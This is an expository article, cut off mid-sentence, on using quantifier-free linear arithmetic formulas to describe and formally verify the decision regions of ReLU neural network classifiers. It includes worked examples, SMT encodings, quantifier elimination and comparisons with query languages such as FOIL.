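# Quantifier-free first-order logic as a language for describing the decision regions of neural networks

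## Decision regions and the formulas that describe them

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input features, and returns one of finitely many classes. It might take a patient's age, cholesterol level and blood pressure and return high or low risk of a heart attack, or take the brightness of 784 pixels in a scanned digit and return a digit from 0 to 9. Since every input gets exactly one class, the classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class. Researchers in formal explainability, which applies the proof methods of software verification to machine learning models, describe these regions with formulas that a program can prove correct. They usually write these formulas in a fragment of first-order logic without quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"), using equations and inequalities over the features joined by "and",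 "or" and "not".

Such formulas are useful because, once proved, they establish how the network classifies every input that satisfies them, including inputs nobody has tried. There are typically infinitely many such inputs, whereas running the network on a thousand variations of a patient's record shows only how it classifies those thousand.

### The classifier

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a stack of layers in one direction. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b), and the network is the composition of its layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds its bias, and applies f. In the hidden layers of a ReLU network, f is the rectifier, ReLU(z) = max{z, 0}. A hidden neuron is active at a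 given input if its weighted sum plus bias is positive, and it then outputs that value unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

The output layer has one neuron for each class and applies no rectifier. The network assigns a point to the class whose neuron has the largest value, and Bollig breaks ties by choosing the class with the lowest number. In training, the last layer usually also applies softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities. Softmax keeps the outputs in the same order, so it never changes which class is chosen. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a 2026 tutorial paper by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, leaves it out for that reason.

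Each feature also has a domain, which is either a finite set of values or a closed interval with finite ends. The feature space consists of all combinations of values from the domains, so for m interval-valued features it is an m-dimensional box. Kolárik and colleagues argue that finite ends are reasonable in practice because a network trains on finitely many examples and its behaviour far outside their range is unpredictable. The proofs also rely on the finite ends, as the example below will show.

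The decision region of a class is the set of points in the feature space to which the network assigns that class. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) calls this the "class space". Decision regions never overlap, and together they fill the feature space. The decision boundary is the set of points where regions of different classes meet.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

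The tutorial by Kolárik and colleagues has a running example with three features, x1, x2 and x3, each ranging over [0, 4]. The feature space is therefore a cube with edges of length 4. There are two hidden neurons and two outputs, and all biases are zero:

    h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)
    h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)
    o1 = h1 − 4h2
    o2 = −h1 + 4h2

The network assigns class c1 if o1 ≥ o2, and class c2 otherwise. At the point (1, 1, 3), the first hidden sum is 2·1 + 3 = 5, so h1 = 5. The second is −1 + 1 − 3 = −3, so that neuron is inactive and h2 = 0. The outputs are o1 = 5 and o2 = −5, so the class is c1. At (0, 4, 0), h1 = 0 and h2 = 4, which gives o1 = −16 and o2 = 16, so the class is c2.

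With so few neurons the whole decision region of c1 is within reach of school algebra. Because o2 is always −o1, class c1 wins exactly when o1 ≥ 0, that is, when h1 ≥ 4h2. Nowhere in the cube is 2x1 + x3 negative, so h1 is simply 2x1 + x3. Now there are two cases. If x2 ≤ x1 + x3, then h2 = 0 and c1 wins. If x2 > x1 + x3, then h2 = x2 − x1 − x3, and the condition becomes 2x1 + x3 ≥ 4(x2 − x1 − x3), which rearranges to

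    6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2.

The points of the first case also satisfy this inequality, since in that case 4x2 ≤ 4x1 + 4x3 ≤ 6x1 + 5x3. So this one inequality describes the decision region of c1 exactly. The decision boundary is the part of the plane 6x1 + 5x3 = 4x2 inside the cube, and the decision region of c2 is a tetrahedron that takes up 4/45 of the cube's volume, roughly 9 per cent.

A case analysis like the one above is harder for trained networks. The heart-attack classifier that Labbaf and colleagues study is small by modern standards, with 13 features and a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, but its analysis would start from 2^50 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Some of these combinations never occur, but finding the ones that do requires a computer.

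### The language of the formulas

The inequality 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 is already a formula of the kind in question. The language starts from one real-valued variable for each input feature. Its smallest statements, the atoms, compare a weighted sum of the variables with a constant:

    a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + am·xm ≥ b

The comparison can also be >, ≤, < or =, and the coefficients and the constant are fixed rational numbers. An atom cannot contain a product of two features, such as x1·x2. Logicians call the theory of these atoms linear real arithmetic, and its quantifier-free part is called QF_LRA in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for the solvers described below.

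Three connectives build larger formulas from smaller ones. If φ and χ are formulas, then so are φ ∧ χ ("φ and χ"), which holds if both parts hold; φ ∨ χ ("φ or χ"), which holds if at least one does; and ¬φ ("not φ"), which holds if φ does not. To check whether a point satisfies a formula, one substitutes its coordinates for the variables, checks each atom by arithmetic, and combines the results using these rules. For instance, the formula (x1 + x3 ≥ 4) ∧ ¬(x2 > 2) holds at (1, 1, 3), because 1 + 3 is at least 4 and 1 is not greater than 2. It fails at (1, 3, 3), because x2 is 3, which is greater than 2.

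Every formula picks out a set of points. A linear inequality picks out the points on one side of a flat surface. "And" gives the overlap of two sets, "or" combines them, and "not" gives everything outside a set.

### Sufficient, necessary and exact descriptions

Labbaf and colleagues define a space explanation of a class c as a formula φ such that the network assigns c to every point in the feature space that satisfies φ. Satisfying φ is therefore a sufficient condition for being classified as c. The impact space of φ is the set of points that satisfy it, so φ is a space explanation of c exactly when its impact space lies inside the decision region of c.

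In the running example, x1 + x3 ≥ 4 is a space explanation of c1. This follows from the exact description of the region, because 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 5(x1 + x3) ≥ 20, while 4x2 is at most 16. The impact space is a prism that fills half of the cube, and the sample (1, 1, 3) lies on its face, since 1 + 3 = 4. The prism covers about 55 per cent of the volume of c1's region. For example, it excludes (1, 1, 1), which the network also assigns to c1, because x1 + x3 is only 2 there. The threshold could be lowered to 3.2 and the formula would still be a space explanation, but any lower threshold would include points of c2 near x1 = 0, x2 = 4.

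If a point fails a space explanation, we cannot infer its class from that failure. Such an inference requires a necessary condition, which is a formula that holds throughout the decision region and perhaps beyond it. The formula x2 ≤ 2x1 + 2x3 is necessary for c1, so any point that violates it belongs to c2. It is not sufficient for c1, because the point (0, 2, 1) satisfies it but has h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, which gives o1 = −3 and class c2.

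Labbaf and colleagues use the term "classification rule" for a formula that is both sufficient and necessary, meaning that it holds at exactly the points of the decision region, as 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 does for c1. A classification rule is also the space explanation with the largest possible impact space. At the other extreme, a formula that only specifies a sample, here x1 = 1 ∧ x2 = 1 ∧ x3 = 3, has an impact space of a single point. A huge range of space explanations lies between these two. Joining two space explanations of c with "or" gives another, whose impact space is larger than either of theirs unless one of those already contained the other. A formula φ is stronger than χ, and χ weaker than φ, when every point that satisfies φ also satisfies χ, so the weaker explanation has the larger impact space.

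The 2025 definition allows formulas that no point of the cube satisfies, such as x1 ≥ 5. It is then trivially true that every point satisfying the formula belongs to c1, and also that every such point belongs to c2. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, fix this by requiring that the formula be satisfiable. They also rename the concept "logical explanation", though the older name is more distinctive.

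### Proving a description correct

No amount of testing can establish that a formula is a space explanation, because the claim concerns every point of a continuous space. The method is to look for a counterexample and prove that none exists. A counterexample would be a point of the feature space that satisfies φ and to which the network assigns some class other than c. All of this except φ itself goes into one formula,

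    ψ = ψ_M ∧ ψ_D ∧ ¬ψ_c,

where ψ_M describes the network, ψ_D the domains, and ¬ψ_c the condition that the class is not c. For the running example and class c1, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues write the three parts out in full. Apart from their choice of variables, they amount to this:

    ψ_M:   h1 = ite(2x1 + x3 > 0, 2x1 + x3, 0)
           ∧ h2 = ite(−x1 + x2 − x3 > 0, −x1 + x2 − x3, 0)
           ∧ o1 = h1 − 4h2 ∧ o2 = −h1 + 4h2
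    ψ_D:   0 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 4 ∧ 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 4
    ¬ψ_c:  o1 < o2

The term ite(t > 0, t, 0) means "if t > 0 then t, else 0", which is ReLU. The equation h = ite(t > 0, t, 0) is shorthand for (t > 0 ∧ h = t) ∨ (t ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0), so ite adds nothing new to the language. The extra variables for neurons and outputs occur only in ψ, while the explanation φ contains only variables for input features.

ψ alone is satisfiable whenever the network assigns some input to another class, so the formula to check is φ ∧ ψ. If some values satisfy it, their x-coordinates are a counterexample. If no values satisfy it, this proves that φ is a space explanation.

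An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides this. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a SAT solver combined with decision procedures for theories such as linear arithmetic over the reals. The SAT solver handles the "and/or" structure, which for a network largely means choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Each choice adds linear constraints, and the arithmetic procedure, commonly a version of the simplex algorithm, checks whether the constraints have a common solution. If they don't, the solver records the conflict to avoid repeating it and tries another choice. The search ends when the solver has found a solution or ruled out every combination.

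For φ = (x1 + x3 ≥ 4), the search can be done by hand without knowing the exact region. If the second neuron is active, then x2 > x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which contradicts the domain of x2. If it is inactive, then h2 = 0, so o1 = h1 and o2 = −h1. The condition o1 < o2 then requires h1 < 0, which is impossible because h1 is a ReLU output. Both cases lead to a contradiction, which proves the formula.

The formula x3 ≥ 3 looks about as plausible but fails the check. A solver would return a counterexample such as (0, 4, 3), where h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, so o1 = −1, o2 = 1 and the class is c2. Raising the threshold to 3.2 eliminates the counterexamples while keeping the explanation in terms of x3 alone.

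A classification rule needs a second query to check whether any point belongs to c but does not satisfy φ, which is the case if ¬φ ∧ ψ_M ∧ ψ_D ∧ ψ_c is satisfiable. For 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, both queries are unsatisfiable. For x1 + x3 ≥ 4, the second query has solutions, including (1, 1, 1).

The claim that the solver proves depends on exactly what ψ contains, including the domains of the variables. If x2 could go up to 10, then x1 + x3 ≥ 4 would no longer be a space explanation of c1, because (4, 10, 0) satisfies it and is classified as c2. The treatment of ties also matters. In the general encoding of Kolárik and colleagues, ¬ψ_c requires some other output to be strictly larger than that of c. This is right for c1 in the example, because the network assigns ties to c1, but it is slightly wrong for c2. The formula 6x1 + 5x3 ≤ 4x2 would pass as an explanation of c2 under this strict version, although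 the network classifies the points on the boundary as c1. Replacing o1 > o2 with o1 ≥ o2 in the query for c2 fixes this.

The network encoded in ψ also differs from the network that runs on a computer. The encoding treats weights and inputs as exact numbers, but hardware rounds them, which could change the result for a point very near the boundary. An encoding in floating-point arithmetic would remove this difference. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues mention this option but use real arithmetic because, they say, sound solving is much harder with floating-point numbers.

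### Where the approach comes from

The scheme comes from program verification, where one proves statements of the form "if the input satisfies this precondition, the output satisfies that postcondition". A space explanation is a precondition for the postcondition "the class is c", with the network in place of the program. Finding a suitable precondition when only the postcondition is known is an instance of abduction. Kolárik and colleagues describe abduction in general terms as finding a formula φ that is consistent with given background facts T and, together with T, implies an observation O. For example, if T is x > 0 and O is x + y > 0, then y = 10 is a solution and y ≥ 0 is a weaker, more informative one.

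*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* states the problem that had become standard in neural network verification by 2017. The task is to find values that satisfy given linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs and agree with the network, or to show that there are none. The query φ ∧ ψ is an instance of this problem. The encoding of networks as formulas now has its own chapter in a textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

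Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva brought abduction to the explanation of classifiers in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), presented at the AAAI conference in 2019. Their abductive explanations fix some of the features at the sample's values and leave the rest free. Interval explanations later let each feature vary within a range. At CAV 2025, a conference on computer-aided verification, Labbaf and colleagues removed all restrictions on the form of an explanation. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, call the resulting concept the most general one that the verification community uses for explaining networks. This is true by definition, since any formula that is sufficient for the class qualifies. Labbaf and colleagues present their paper as an application of existing techniques, chiefly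 Craig interpolation, which extracts a formula from a proof of unsatisfiability. Their new contribution was to obtain a proved formula relating several features from a single solver query.

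## Why the formulas contain no quantifiers

By definition, a space explanation can be any logical formula that is sufficient for the class, with or without quantifiers. Labbaf and colleagues built their prototype tool, SpEXplAIn, for QF_LRA. They list three benefits of space explanations, all of which quantified formulas would also offer: the impact space can have any shape, the formulas can relate several features, and users can merge or intersect explanations.

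Two papers from the Instituto Federal do Ceará in Brazil come closer to giving a reason. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, use quantifier-free formulas over linear real arithmetic because they want guaranteed correctness and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers can process such formulas. A MILP solver optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, point out that a MILP problem without a function to optimise is a satisfiability problem. They give each ReLU a binary variable z. The neuron's output must be 0 if z = 1 and must equal the weighted sum if z = 0.

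The stated reasons are therefore correctness and the availability of software. Correctness does not favour quantifier-free formulas, since one can also prove quantified formulas correct. The availability of software is a better reason, but it doesn't explain why the software handles this fragment so well. The arguments below explain that mostly from the theory of linear arithmetic, and some of them are weaker than they look.

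### The guarantee has a quantifier, the explanation does not

The quantifier in the definition of a space explanation is part of the claim about the formula φ, not part of φ itself. The claim is that for all x in the feature space, if φ(x) then the class is c. This claim has no free variables and is either true or false, whereas φ has a free variable for each feature it mentions, so it is true of some points and false of others.

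Abductive explanations show the difference. For the sample (1, 1, 3) in the running example, Kolárik and colleagues give the explanation x1 = 1 ∧ x3 = 3. The formula needs no clause about x2 because the guarantee already covers every point of the cube that satisfies the formula, with x2 anywhere from 0 to 4. Similarly, Queiroz and colleagues define an abductive explanation with a "for all" over the values of every feature, while the explanation itself is only a list of equations.

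Even the guarantee can be checked without writing a quantifier, because the solver only looks for a counterexample. Every satisfiability query has an implicit "there exists" in front of all its variables, and that single layer of quantifiers is enough as long as φ contains none of its own.

### Checking a single input

Anyone can check whether an input satisfies a quantifier-free explanation by substituting the input's values into it, without a solver or the network. For the heart-attack network, several of the algorithms that Labbaf and colleagues tried produce explanations with an average of 51 equations and inequalities. With 13 features, checking a patient against 51 of these takes at most 663 multiplications, some additions and a few "and" and "or" operations.

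Compare a formula that describes the points lying safely inside the region of c1, in the sense that no change of up to ½ in each feature alters the class:

    ρ(x):  ∀y ( (y is in the cube ∧ |y1 − x1| ≤ ½ ∧ |y2 − x2| ≤ ½ ∧ |y3 − x3| ≤ ½)
                → the network assigns c1 to y )

Every point of the cube that satisfies ρ belongs to c1, because y can be x itself. So ρ guarantees the class, as a space explanation should. But to find out whether (1, 1, 3) satisfies ρ, we have to check a condition on infinitely many points y around it, which takes a solver query (or some algebra) for each input.

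Some formulas with quantifiers are easy to check, however. The formula "there exist values of h1, h2, o1 and o2 that agree with the network, and o1 ≥ o2" has four existential quantifiers, but running the network on an input produces the only values that could work. ρ is harder to check because x does not determine y. The difficulty of checking is therefore a strong argument against formulas like ρ, but for formulas that merely quantify over hidden neurons, it shows only that the user would need the network's weights.

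### What a solver has to decide

Deciding whether a QF_LRA formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because every satisfiable formula has a short certificate, a list of which atoms are true and, for each false equation, which side is larger. To verify the certificate, one checks that these truth values make the formula true, then uses linear programming to check in polynomial time that the corresponding linear inequalities have a common solution. The problem is NP-hard because Boolean satisfiability reduces to it by replacing each Boolean variable p_i with the atom x_i > 0.

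Under the same replacement, "for every truth value of p" becomes "for every real number x", so quantified linear arithmetic includes the problem of deciding quantified Boolean formulas. That problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. Fischer and Rabin proved a higher lower bound in 1974, showing that every decision procedure for the first-order theory of real addition, even a nondeterministic one, takes exponentially many steps on some formulas. In 1975 Ferrante and Rackoff gave a procedure that runs in doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^(cn)) for a formula of length n and some constant c.

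These bounds concern formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" may alternate any number of times. Nobody proposes explanations like that, so the comparison of NP with exponential time overstates how much harder a single quantifier in φ would make the query. The quantifier's position matters more. If φ has the form "there exists y such that …", φ ∧ ψ remains an ordinary satisfiability query, since we can delete the quantifier and let the solver search for y along with the other variables. If φ is ρ, the query is whether there exists x such that for all y something holds. The solver's implicit "there exists" does not cover the "for all", and deciding such formulas in general is believed to be harder than any problem in NP.

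Even an existential quantifier, which is otherwise harmless, becomes awkward under negation, because "not there exists" means "for all not". The second query for a classification rule contains ¬φ, so an existential quantifier in φ becomes universal there. If φ has no quantifiers, both queries stay within QF_LRA.

The same issue arises when comparing two explanations. To check whether φ implies χ throughout the feature space, one asks the solver whether φ ∧ ¬χ ∧ ψ_D is satisfiable, where ψ_D again describes the domains. The domains matter because x1 + x3 ≥ 7 implies x1 ≥ 3 inside the cube, where x3 is at most 4, but not for arbitrary real numbers. The query is in QF_LRA if neither formula contains quantifiers, but not if χ begins with "there exists".

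So users can join, intersect, negate and compare quantifier-free explanations without leaving the fragment that solvers handle well. Labbaf and colleagues mention both merging and implication checks as advantages, which makes this the theoretical argument closest to what they say.

Implication cannot rank every pair of explanations. In the running example, x1 + x3 ≥ 4 and x3 ≥ 3.2 are both space explanations of c1, but neither implies the other, since (4, 0, 0) satisfies only the first and (0, 0, 3.2) only the second. On the heart-attack network, Labbaf and colleagues compared two ways of computing explanations by varying age and cholesterol while keeping all other features fixed. After they had reduced the formulas as far as possible, one method's space strictly contained the other's in 65 per cent of cases, and neither contained the other in the remaining 35 per cent.

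### Eliminating the hidden neurons

An explanation in terms of input features must not contain the variables that the network's encoding uses for hidden neurons. Leaving out quantifiers is not enough to ensure this. The formula h2 = 0 has no quantifier and picks out a definite set of inputs, but using it requires computing h2, and a hidden neuron generally has no meaning that a doctor would recognise. Researchers therefore also require φ to contain only input variables. Kolárik and colleagues keep this requirement even in their 2026 framework, where a user can steer the computation by specifying the states of hidden neurons.

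The two requirements together rule out the most direct description of a decision region. Reading it off the network, we would describe c1 inside the cube as

    ∃h1 ∃h2 ( h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3) ∧ h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3) ∧ h1 ≥ 4h2 ).

Deleting the quantifiers would turn h1 and h2 into free variables. Quantifier elimination instead converts a quantified formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers, using only the variables that were already free. Grohe, Standke, Steegmans and colleagues recall in *Query languages for neural networks* (2024) that such an equivalent exists for every first-order formula over the real numbers, including formulas that multiply variables together. For linear formulas, Fourier–Motzkin elimination is enough.

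In the example, h1 is easy to eliminate. Since 2x1 + x3 is never negative in the cube, we can put 2x1 + x3 in place of h1. For h2, note that the condition h1 ≥ 4h2 only limits how large h2 may be. We can therefore replace the equation for h2 with two inequalities, h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ −x1 + x2 − x3. If any value that satisfies both is small enough, then so is the smallest such value, which is exactly the output of the ReLU. This leaves

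    ∃h2 ( 0 ≤ h2  ∧  −x1 + x2 − x3 ≤ h2  ∧  h2 ≤ (2x1 + x3)/4 ).

Now comes the Fourier–Motzkin step. A number h2 that respects all the bounds exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. Here there are two lower bounds and one upper bound, so the formula is equivalent to

    0 ≤ (2x1 + x3)/4  ∧  −x1 + x2 − x3 ≤ (2x1 + x3)/4.

The left inequality always holds in the cube. Multiplying the right one by 4 and rearranging gives 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, the same rule as in the earlier case analysis.

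Replacing the ReLU equation with inequalities was a shortcut that works for c1 but not for c2, whose condition requires h2 to be *large*. In general one splits each ReLU into its active and inactive cases, rewrites the formula as a list of conjunctions joined by "or", and eliminates the variable from each conjunction separately. To remove "for all y", one rewrites it as "there is no y such that not …". If there are several quantifiers, one starts with the innermost. Strict inequalities cause no difficulty, since between any two different real numbers there is always a third. (Over the whole numbers the step would fail, because 1 < h < 2 has no solution even though 1 < 2.)

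For any linear formula with quantifiers, some formula without them describes the same set of inputs. Giving up quantifiers therefore loses no expressive power, but it may make formulas longer. One step of Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes a variable by replacing its p lower bounds and q upper bounds with p·q inequalities. If the inequalities split evenly between lower and upper bounds at every step, 20 of them become 100 after one step, 2,500 after two and 1,562,500 after three. Many of the new inequalities are usually redundant, but finding out which takes further work.

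ReLU networks mostly avoid this kind of growth. Once we fix which hidden neurons are active (the activation pattern), equations determine the value of every neuron, so we can eliminate the neuron variables by substitution. But the exact description then needs a separate case for each activation pattern that occurs in the region, unless some cases merge as they did above.

The formula ρ is a small example of the cost in length. Its worst case is the point y with y1 and y3 as small, and y2 as large, as the cube and the distance of ½ allow. Working this out gives six inequalities joined by "or":

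    6x1 ≥ 19   ∨   5x3 ≥ 18.5   ∨   6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 21.5
    ∨   6x1 ≥ 4x2 + 5   ∨   5x3 ≥ 4x2 + 4.5   ∨   6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 + 7.5

We can now check (1, 1, 3) quickly. The last inequality holds because 6 + 15 = 21, which is at least 4 + 7.5 = 11.5. We do the elimination only once, and it replaces the proof we would otherwise have needed for each input.

Full elimination is rarely practical for a trained network, and Labbaf and colleagues call it computationally demanding even for drawing two-dimensional projections of an explanation. SpEXplAIn uses Craig interpolation instead. An interpolant of the formula for the sample and the formula ψ may contain only variables that appear in both. Those are the input features, so the hidden neurons drop out without an elimination step. The interpolant usually covers only part of the decision region, because any formula over the input features qualifies if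 the sample's formula implies it and it implies the exact description of the region. Eliminating the neurons from ψ and negating the result would give the weakest interpolant, which describes the whole region.

Grohe and colleagues describe a way to avoid both quantifiers and neuron variables by allowing ReLU itself as a symbol. We can then write an output directly in terms of the inputs, for example o1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3) − 4·ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3). This is compact for shallow networks but almost useless as an explanation, because it is the network written on one line, and each ReLU still hides a choice between two cases.

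A quantifier-free formula is easy to evaluate but can still be hard to read. For the digit-recognition network, the algorithm that produces the weakest explanations returned 67,330.6 equations and inequalities on average. Leopardi and colleagues, who belong to the group that developed SpEXplAIn, call the formulas from three of its other algorithms "machine-level complex and unreadable". For ρ, the quantified version, "no change of up to ½ in each feature alters the class", is arguably easier for most people to understand than the six inequalities. Whether people can read a quantifier-free formula depends on its length and on what its atoms look like, and only tests on actual formulas can settle that.

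### Languages that keep their quantifiers

Other researchers keep the quantifiers because they want a language for asking questions about a model rather than for describing a region. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas et al., 2021) proposes FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic, for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes, positive and negative. Its variables range over partial inputs, in which each feature is 0, 1 or undefined (⊥). Its two basic predicates are Pos(x), which means that x is a complete input and the model classifies it as positive, and x ⊆ y, which means that y agrees with x on every feature that x defines.

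The paper's example is a bank that decides on loans from seven features, of which the fifth is having children and the sixth is being married. The query

    ∃x ( Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x )

asks whether the model would ever grant a loan to a married person without children. FOIL can also express the condition that y is an abductive explanation of x, by saying that all completions of y receive the same class as x and that no smaller part of y has this property. Here the explanation y is a *value* of a variable, and the quantifiers belong to the question about it.

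How hard such queries are to answer depends on the model as well as the query. In *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection*, a forerunner of FOIL, Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux showed that a single quantifier can make a query intractable for ReLU networks. One can convert any Boolean formula into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time, so asking whether the network classifies at least one input as positive amounts to asking whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard. By the same conversion, asking whether it classifies every input as positive is coNP-hard.

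FOIL queries are easier to evaluate on decision trees, where those with only existential quantifiers take polynomial time. But in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023) proved that evaluating FOIL on decision trees is in general hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP and adds one more alternation of "for all" and "there exists" at each level. They also showed that FOIL cannot express the query for a *minimum* sufficient reason, a smallest possible set of features that guarantees the class, because FOIL cannot compare the sizes of sets.

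Their replacements add such a comparison and limit the use of quantifiers. DT-FOIL restricts what a quantifier may range over, and its queries take polynomial time. Q-DT-FOIL also allows unrestricted quantifiers as long as they do not alternate, but its queries require a constant number of calls to a SAT solver. OPT-DT-FOIL queries find the best explanation by a criterion the user chooses, using a polynomial number of SAT calls. One such query finds the smallest set of features whose change would alter the class. In one 500-leaf tree trained on images of digits, that set was a single pixel for a picture of a 3. The implementation covers part of these languages and takes seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features.

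For numerical features, Grohe and colleagues study FO(R, F), which is first-order logic over the real numbers with an extra symbol F for the function that the network computes. Among their examples is a counterfactual query for a person a whom a bank has refused credit. It asks for the closest input x that would have been accepted, where acceptance means an output above 0.9 and d measures distance:

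    F(x) > 0.9  ∧  ∀y ( F(y) > 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a) )

With the strict inequality >, this query has no answer for a ReLU network that rejected a. The network's output is continuous, so whenever F(x) is above 0.9, the output is also above 0.9 at some point slightly closer to a, and therefore no such point is the closest. Replacing > with ≥ fixes the query.

We can put the repaired query to the running example by taking F = o2 − o1, a threshold of 0 instead of 0.9, the sample (1, 1, 3) as a, and the largest change in any single feature as the distance. If x and y must stay within the cube, the answer is

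    x1 = 0 ∧ x2 = 20/9 ∧ x3 = 16/9,

a point on the decision boundary at distance 11/9 from the sample. The question has a quantifier and the answer has none. This is how evaluation works for FO(R, F) in general: one replaces F with a formula that defines the network, eliminates the quantifiers, and returns a quantifier-free formula for the set of solutions.

According to Grohe and colleagues, evaluating a fixed query in this way takes time polynomial in the size of the network's description. This is consistent with the NP-hardness result of Barceló and colleagues, who let the number of input features grow, because Grohe and colleagues fix that number along with the query. The exponential part of the running time comes mainly from the number of variables and quantifiers, so a polynomial bound for each fixed number of features is of little practical use when the features are 784 pixels. Grohe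 and colleagues call the algorithms "notoriously complex" and treat FO(R, F) mainly as a benchmark for what a query language should be able to express.

They single out a more manageable part of it, the linear queries whose only quantifiers are universal ones at the front. Linear programming techniques can evaluate these queries. The guarantee behind a space explanation is a query of this kind. In the running example, with F = o1 − o2, it is ∀x (φ(x) → F(x) ≥ 0), where φ also includes the limits of the cube.

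## What the language can and cannot say about a decision region

Every decision region of a ReLU network with rational weights and biases can be described exactly by a quantifier-free linear formula. The proof is constructive, so it also shows how to write the formula and how long it can get.

### Writing down the exact formula

A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable activation patterns. Let P be one of these patterns and let c be a class.

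In the first hidden layer, each neuron's sum is a linear expression in the features, meaning a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If P marks the neuron as active, its output is this expression. Otherwise its output is 0, which is also linear. The second layer adds up multiples of these outputs, so its sums are linear in the features too, and the same holds for every later layer. This gives a linear expression z_j(x) for the sum of each hidden neuron j and a linear expression o_k(x) for the output of each class k, all with rational coefficients.

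These expressions match the network only at inputs whose activation pattern is P. Those are the inputs with z_j(x) > 0 for every neuron that P marks as active and z_j(x) ≤ 0 for every other hidden neuron. (The first-layer expressions are always correct. If their signs agree with P, the second-layer expressions are correct too, and so on.) These sign conditions give N atoms, one per hidden neuron. The class condition adds one atom for each other class k, namely o_c(x) ≥ o_k(x), or o_c(x) > o_k(x) if ties go to k.

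These atoms, joined by "and", describe a polyhedron, a convex set with flat faces, some of which may be excluded because of the strict inequalities. The formulas for all 2^N patterns are then joined by "or". Every input has exactly one activation pattern, so the whole formula holds at an input exactly when the network assigns that input to c.

For class c1 in the running example, the four patterns give

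    h1 active, h2 active:      2x1 + x3 > 0 ∧ −x1 + x2 − x3 > 0 ∧ 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0
    h1 active, h2 inactive:    2x1 + x3 > 0 ∧ −x1 + x2 − x3 ≤ 0 ∧ 2x1 + x3 ≥ 0
    h1 inactive, h2 active:    2x1 + x3 ≤ 0 ∧ −x1 + x2 − x3 > 0 ∧ 4x1 − 4x2 + 4x3 ≥ 0
    h1 inactive, h2 inactive:  2x1 + x3 ≤ 0 ∧ −x1 + x2 − x3 ≤ 0 ∧ 0 ≥ 0

Within the cube, h1 is inactive only on the edge x1 = x3 = 0, where the network assigns c1 only to the origin. Everywhere else in the cube, the two cases for h2 merge, as in the earlier case analysis. The twelve atoms reduce to the single rule 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0, which is also correct on the edge.

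The theorem needs rational weights because atoms have rational coefficients. If a network assigned c1 where x1 ≥ √2·x2, no formula in the language would describe the region exactly. This hardly matters in practice, because computers store weights as binary fractions, which are rational. Grohe and colleagues say that compiling such a formula from a ReLU network is straightforward. Kolárik and colleagues note that their encoding also works for any network without cycles, including convolutional ones, and for any activation function made of straight pieces. The proof above extends in the same way, with one case for each piece. Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, can also describe ReLU networks exactly.

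### A region that needs "or"

Most decision regions don't reduce to one inequality. Consider a network with two features, each ranging over [0, 4], and ties going to c1:

    h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
    h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
    o1 = h1 + h2
    o2 = 1

At most one of the hidden neurons is active at a time, and o1 = |x1 − x2|. The network therefore assigns c1 exactly where |x1 − x2| ≥ 1, that is, where

    x1 − x2 ≥ 1  ∨  x2 − x1 ≥ 1.

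The c1 region consists of two triangles in opposite corners of the square, with a strip of c2 between them. Linear inequalities joined only by "and" cannot describe it, because they define a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) belong to c1, but their midpoint (2, 2) belongs to c2. A conjunction that is a space explanation of c1 must stay inside one triangle, so it covers at most half of the region, and a single box covers at most a quarter. The conjunction x1 − x2 < 1 ∧ x2 − x1 < 1 describes the strip.

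### From formulas back to networks

Sets defined by linear formulas are called semilinear. Allowing quantifiers would not add any sets, since quantifier elimination turns every quantified linear formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers. The theorem above thus states that every decision region is semilinear. Conversely, every semilinear set that satisfies a condition on its boundary is a decision region of some ReLU network.

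To see why, start with a formula built by "and" and "or" from atoms of the form t(x) ≥ 0. Replace each atom by its left side t(x), each "and" by a minimum and each "or" by a maximum. The result is a function F that is at least 0 exactly where the formula holds. A ReLU network can compute F, because

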